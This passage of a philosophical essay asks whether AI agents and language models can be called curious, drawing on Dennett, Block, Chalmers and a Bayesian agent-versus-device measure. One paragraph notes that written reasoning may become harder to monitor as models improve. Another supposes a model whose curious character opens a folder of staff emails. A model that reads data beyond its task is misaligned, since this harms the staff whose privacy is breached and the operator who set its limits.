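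Written intentions can also be a poor guide to what a model achieves. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five recent models choose batches of experiments in searches for better proteins, catalysts and other chemicals. The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning. Another model rated how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore. These ratings were unrelated to how rare the chosen options were or how much they differed from earlier ones, and only weakly related to how much new ground they covered. The models stayed close to candidates already listed in the prompt, regardless of what they wrote.

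Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely intend to explore but can't tell where they are most uncertain. Two of their results support this. Adding a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty made the models' choices match their stated intention more closely, and removing the list of past results from the prompt improved the match further. Telling the models to explore made no difference. Sincerity is harder to establish, because "balance exploration and exploitation" is a stock phrase in writing about such problems, and a model could be imitating it. Even a sincere intention to explore would be instrumental here, because the search had an assigned goal.

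The same caution applies to a model that writes "I'm curious what's in this folder". An investigator can intervene on that sentence too, by deleting it or replacing it with a different reason and seeing whether the model still opens the folder. Rahn and colleagues similarly stopped their model after each word of its reasoning and had it finish the thought 20 times. Early in one game, the words gradually determined which arm it chose. By step 17, it chose the same arm whatever it wrote next.

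Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI reports that researchers there and elsewhere worry that changes in training methods or data, or even continued scaling, could make it harder to monitor. Deciding whether to open one file takes very little reasoning, so it is probably one of the first decisions a capable model will make without writing down a reason.

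## Whether curiosity is only an observer's label

Investigators with a complete record of an agent's choices, and the ability to inspect the computation behind each one, might still disagree about whether the agent was curious, because they might disagree about what "curious" means. The word could refer to a further fact about the agent, or it could just summarise facts the investigators already have.

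### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) approaches the question through three stances an observer can take to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, the observer uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will work as designed. For example, someone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on springs or batteries. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

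The physical, design and intentional stances can all predict that an agent will read the sign when both doors are unbolted. From the physical stance, someone would have to trace the currents through the agent's chips. From the design stance, someone who knows how the agent was trained expects it to repeat what training reinforced. From the intentional stance, the agent wants the prize and knows that the sign gives its location, so it will read the sign. If someone bolts the left door, the design stance still predicts that the agent will read the sign, as a cached seeker does, but the intentional stance predicts that it will walk past, as an instrumental seeker does.

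The intentional stance works on people, most other mammals and chess computers, and even a little on lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

### Which desires an observer ascribes by default

Dennett's basic rule for the intentional stance is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have. For people, these begin with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation and entertainment. Another rule is to attribute a desire for whatever the system believes is the best means to its other ends.

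According to the convergence argument, nearly every agent in unfamiliar surroundings has reason to seek useful information. An observer who follows Dennett's rules will therefore ascribe an instrumental desire for information to almost any agent before seeing it act. The observer learns very little about the particular agent from this, because the ascription follows from the agent having some goal and pursuing it sensibly.

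Under these rules, an observer can't ascribe a terminal desire for information so easily. Dennett says that bizarre or harmful desires require a special story, as false beliefs do. Wanting to know things is ordinary in people, and others often accept "I just wanted to know" without asking for a further reason. But a prize-finding agent's purpose gives it no reason to want useless facts. The observer has grounds for ascribing that desire only when the agent seeks more information than its other goals justify. If the sign is worth 5 to the agent as a way to find the prize, and the agent accepts a loss of 7 to read it, the observer has to explain the extra 2. Past training with an exploration bonus might be part of the explanation.

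An observer who follows Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs would also expect a system to be indifferent to useless facts. The rule is to ascribe to the system the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. For example, someone sitting in a room could easily work out the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, but normally doesn't because it doesn't matter to them.

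### Excess as a mistake

An observer who sees an agent read a useless sign can either attribute another desire to the agent or keep the attributed desires unchanged and conclude that the agent is less rational than it seemed. Dennett allows both, and recommends starting by assuming perfect rationality and revising that assumption downwards as circumstances require.

Jago argues in *Belief and Bounded Rationality* that this leaves the observer with no method for making the revisions. A perfectly rational student who knew the rules of logic would get full marks in a first-year exam, and a perfectly rational mathematician who knew some axioms would believe every theorem that follows from them. Real students and mathematicians fall short, but no single measure captures how far. Someone may prove a difficult theorem and then miss an easy consequence of it. An observer therefore can't measure an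 agent's competence on one task and assume the same level on another.

This matters for the sign because the agent has to infer that the sign is useless from three facts: the left door is bolted, it will stay bolted, and trying the right door takes no effort. The agent might know all three without drawing that conclusion. Jago holds that we should not ascribe a belief to an agent if its cognitive limits would prevent it from assenting to that belief. By that standard, an observer should check that the agent can recognise the sign as useless before treating its reading of the sign as evidence of a desire.

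Giving an agent more time to think provides some evidence about why it reads useless signs. If it reads them because it hasn't worked out that they are useless, more time should make it read fewer. A terminal seeker should keep reading them, and might get better at finding them. This evidence would be imperfect, since an agent can use extra time badly.

Dennett says there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what people believe and want when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. The same could be true of an agent whose behaviour fits equally well with a slight taste for information or a slight tendency to err. This leaves open what an observer means by calling an agent curious in clearer cases, where that description works well.

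### Curiosity as a convenient description

On the convenience view, "curious" is a useful word for the observer and nothing more. The argument runs as follows:

1. Calling an agent curious is a way of predicting what it will do.
2. Such predictions can succeed whether or not the thing in question has any desires.
3. Someone who knew enough about the agent's physical workings could make the same predictions without mentioning desires.
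4. So the label states no fact about the agent beyond its usefulness to the observer.

The electrician's remark about lightning supports the second premise. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, similarly describes the success of the stance as a pragmatic matter that we can settle without asking whether the object really has beliefs. An example that Dennett credits to Robert Nozick supports the third premise. Martians far more intelligent than us might predict everything that happens on Wall Street by tracking subatomic particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict people than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat.

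Dennett accepts the example but rejects the conclusion. Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't see this would have missed something real. An agent that wants to know what the sign says could likewise walk along either wall, use a camera or ask a guard. Describing the agent's desire, rather than its movements, shows what these actions have in common. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

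The convenience view is more plausible when the label predicts nothing new. Dennett imagines treating a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we learn nothing from it, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. An observer who waits to see which signs an agent reads, and then attributes to it a curiosity about exactly the facts on them, has done the same thing. The attribution is useful only if it predicts the agent's next choices.

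### Curiosity as a real pattern

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than a verbatim copy, whether or not anyone has found it. As an example, he prints 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some dots changed at random. Copying the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A description such as "ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is much shorter when few dots have changed, but if enough dots have changed, listing the exceptions uses up the whole saving.

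The corresponding argument about curiosity is:

1. A pattern in a record is real if it allows a description shorter than a verbatim copy.
2. For some agents, the description that predicts best for its length includes a desire for information.
3. Being curious is nothing more than being an agent of which this is true.
4. So those agents really are curious.

Suppose an agent enters the room 100 times with the left door bolted. The sign carries a new useless fact each time, and its distance varies. On 30 visits, walking to the sign subtracts less than 3 from the agent's total, and the agent reads it on 28 of them. On the other 70, the walk subtracts more than 3, and the agent reads the sign twice. One observer of this record thinks the agent wants only prizes and makes mistakes, while another thinks it also values each fact at 3.

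| Description | Exceptions | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only prizes | 30 | 85 |
| Wants prizes and values each fact at 3 | 4 | 22 |

A verbatim copy takes 100 bits. Each observer also needs bits to state the description itself, and the second observer needs more because that description includes an extra desire. The second description is still shorter overall if stating the desire takes fewer than about 63 bits. The saving grows with the length of the record, while the desire needs to be stated only once.

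Both observers, however, have found a pattern that helps predict the agent's choices in the room with the bolted door. The first predicts 70 per cent of them correctly and the second 96 per cent. Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. If both allow for their errors when choosing odds, both get rich, and there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. By Dennett's standard, a system has the beliefs that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it, which favours the second observer. But he allows that two interpretations can be about equally good and better than any others.

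A third observer is a harder problem for the pattern view. This one ascribes no desire for facts, only the rule "read any sign that is close enough". The rule has the same four exceptions as the desire and is at least as short to state, so the record supports a routine just as strongly as it supports a desire.

More varied records can show whether a set of routines or a single desire better describes the agent. Suppose the agent can learn useless facts from buttons, maps and guards as well as from signs. Describing its routines takes a separate rule for each source, while one desire covers them all. If each rule took 20 bits to state and the desire took 40, the desire would give the shorter description once the agent used three sources. On the pattern view, then, the case for calling an agent curious grows with the variety of ways it finds things out, and is weak for an agent that only reads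 signs.

### Curiosity as an internal fact

Other philosophers think that patterns in behaviour are only evidence of desires, and that the desires themselves are inside the agent. Their argument can be put like this:

1. Two agents could make the same choices in every situation although different processes produced those choices.
2. A desire is an internal state that helps to cause an agent's choices.
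3. One of the two agents could have such a state while the other lacked it.
4. So no amount of behaviour can settle whether an agent is curious.

The best-known example for the first premise comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table its programmers filled in beforehand. A curious version would have a table listing what a curious agent would do in every situation the machine could meet. It would press the button that announces a useless fact, walk to a sign when the loss was below 3, and stop once it had received the answer. But nothing in it would represent what it didn't know or give value to finding out.

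Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places this disagreement in a longer history. In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone. David Lewis asked how an interpreter could do so from all the physical facts about the person. For an AI system, Chalmers proposes starting from the computational facts, including the network's structure, weights and activations, together with relevant facts about its environment. Investigators can know these facts almost completely for an AI system, but not for a human brain.

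Chalmers finds two principles in many theories of what an internal state represents. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. On the use principle, what it represents depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. A terminal desire for knowledge would plausibly have to satisfy both principles. Some state would have to track what the agent doesn't know and push the agent towards finding out, even when no other goal was at stake. The intervention described earlier, in which investigators suppress the agent's representation of the prize, tests the second requirement.

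The use principle also implies that investigators need some behavioural evidence, because they have to see what the agent does to learn what a state drives. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* makes a related case against reading beliefs and desires from a model's internals alone.

A defender of the pattern view can reply that Block's table could never exist for an interesting agent. The table needs about a million rows if situations differ in 20 yes-or-no features, and about 10³⁰ if they differ in 100. An agent that fits in a computer and copes with such variety has to calculate its choices somehow, so its behaviour is some evidence of how it works inside.

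Dennett makes a similar point with a thermostat. A simple one could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so it hardly has beliefs about heat. A thermostat that could also recognise shivering people, infer from geography that it is somewhere cold, and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer would need a far more complicated internal structure, which would suit fewer other jobs. Dennett concludes that his apparently shallow test of belief severely constrains what is inside a genuine believer.

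This narrows the gap between the two views for versatile agents, but not by much for simple ones. In the room with two doors, a four-row table could cover every combination of sign or no sign and bolt or no bolt. An agent with that table could pass for a terminal seeker in every test that used only those features.

### A probability that something is an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional errors. They give the two kinds of description equal probability at the start and apply Bayes' rule:

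P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the recorded actions, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions.

One experiment tested whether a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons was better described as an agent trying to reach one of the balloons or as a device reacting to its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36. When it just turned each time it met a wall, it counted as a device, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

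None of the four goals was to explore. A triangle that moved around the grid to see all of it would have earned no credit for exploring, and might well have been classified as a device. The general method allows exploration as a goal, because a goal can depend on everything the agent has seen and done.

For a choice between two options, their formula gives a record of T choices the probability

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, m)]

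where m is how many times the agent chose the option that best served the goal, and C(T, m) is the number of ways to pick m items out of T. The same formula applies to a device, separately for each cue it can react to, with m counting how often it chose one of the options.

In 20 visits to the room, the left door is bolted on half of them and the sign has a new useless fact each time. An instrumental seeker reads the sign on the ten visits when it is useful. A terminal seeker that values each fact at 3 reads it on all 20. The observer considers two equally likely goals, getting only prizes and getting both prizes and facts. The table shows the resulting probability that each seeker is an agent.

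| What the possible device reacts to | Instrumental seeker | Terminal seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sign | Over 99.9% | 33% |
| The sign and the bolt | 74% | 74% |

If the observer assumes that both are agents, the method separates their goals well. The odds are about 185,000 to 1 that the terminal seeker, which always reads, wants facts as well as prizes, and equally high that the other agent wants only prizes. The method is much worse at distinguishing the terminal seeker from a device that reads every sign it sees, because both descriptions fit the record perfectly. If the observer leaves facts off the list of possible goals, the probability that the terminal seeker is an agent falls below 0.01 per cent in both rows.

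Orseau and colleagues' measure makes the pattern view precise, but its result still depends on which goals and cues the observer thinks of. They accept this and describe the probability as subjective. The measure also sets aside the internal view. They note that the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well.

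Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention is harder to pass than a test of fit to one record of behaviour, because it also covers choices in situations that may never arise, but a large enough lookup table would still pass it.

### Quasi-desires and role play

Language models make the question more pressing because they talk as if they had desires. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that the better these models imitate human language, the more easily people see them as more human-like than they are. Describing them with words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourages this. Shanahan recommends that we keep reminding ourselves how the systems work. When a model writes "I'd love to know more", for example, we would remember that training on human writing made such sentences likely.

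A related suggestion is that the model is playing an inquisitive character, whose curiosity is no more the model's own than Hamlet's indecision is the actor's. This fits how easily a prompt can change a model's manner. But a character's curiosity can still have real and harmful effects. A model playing an inquisitive assistant might open a folder of staff emails, and an operator who wants to predict whether it will do so has to know what the character wants.

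*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the way people already talk about language models gives a defeasible basis for ascribing beliefs and desires to them, as long as we understand these states in undemanding terms. It calls for more caution about consciousness. Further evidence can overturn these ascriptions, so someone who calls a model curious because it asks eager questions should give up the label if it shows no interest in the answers.

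In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a vocabulary that sets the dispute aside. He describes the models people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. As Congdon (2025) reports in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a system has a quasi-desire if an observer can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Whether it also has a genuine desire is a separate question. Chalmers considers quasi-states easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has a quasi-desire to cover the flat.

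Congdon objects that this definition makes quasi-desires too easy to have. ELIZA, a very basic chatbot from the 1960s, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet ELIZA and a modern language model seem to differ in more than degree. A stricter scheme of interpretation would answer part of this objection. If a program asks the same question after the user has answered it, "wants to know the answer" is a poor predictor of its behaviour, and the program shouldn't count as having even a quasi-desire for the answer. A stricter scheme can also distinguish wanting information as a means from wanting it as an end. A model has a terminal quasi-desire for information if the best interpretation of its choices, including choices about useless facts, requires one.

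Congdon also objects that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, for example by telling it to act as a villain. States that change so easily look more like context-dependent predictions than a psychology. Chalmers ties quasi-agents to the memory of particular conversations, so one reply is that different conversations contain different quasi-agents, some curious and some not. This reply works less well when the reversal happens mid-conversation. On this view, it is often more useful to ask about a particular quasi-agent's curiosity than the model's, as with the company that needs to know about the quasi-agent repairing its billing software.

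### Whether the doubt extends to animals and people

The argument for the convenience view isn't specific to machines. If Martians could do without the intentional stance for a trained agent, they could also do without it for a macaque or a physicist. But Dennett points out that they would still need it for themselves. In observing, theorising and making predictions, they treat themselves as having beliefs and goals, so they must already have these concepts and know of at least one case where they apply. People who argue that curiosity is only a label are in the same position if they wanted to find out whether it was, because they treat themselves as curious.

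*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that training makes language models reproduce the observable patterns of human conversation and thought, so behaviour that looks curious could be imitation. The same doubt doesn't apply to animals. A macaque that gives up water to get early news didn't learn to do so from descriptions of curious monkeys, so its behaviour is stronger evidence of curiosity than the same behaviour in a language model. This difference in evidence doesn't show that curiosity would be a different thing in a model that had it.

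People can also say what they want, but Dennett doubts that such statements simply report desires that were already there. Someone who asks for baked beans doesn't want a particular number of them, but if the waiter insisted on a number, the customer would have to name one. Language thus makes people declare desires more specific than the ones they had, and people who keep their word then acquire an interest in getting exactly what they declared. So a person who says "I want to know this for its own sake" may partly create the desire by saying so. To test whether the same happens in a language model, an experimenter could have it declare an interest in a building's age in some conversations and not in others, then offer to tell it the age in return for some tedious work.

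### Two agents with the same label

Two agents may both be called "curious" because they read a lot of files, but one may stop when an operator supplies the facts it needs while the other keeps reading. Under both the pattern view and the internal view, this is a difference between the agents. Even someone who holds the convenience view has a practical reason to describe them differently.

The harder case is a pair of agents that would behave alike in every situation, although one calculates what the sign is worth from the value of the prize and the value of the facts, while the other looks up its choices in a table. On the pattern view, the two don't differ in curiosity, because any description that fits one agent's choices fits the other's. But developers can change an agent as well as its surroundings. With both doors unbolted, the prize at 10 and the facts at 3, both agents accept a loss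 of up to 8 to read the sign. If developers double the value that the first agent places on the prize, its limit rises to 13, and its choices in every other room adjust too. To get the same result from the second agent, they have to rewrite every row of the table that the change affects. A few training examples might correct some of those rows and leave the rest unchanged.
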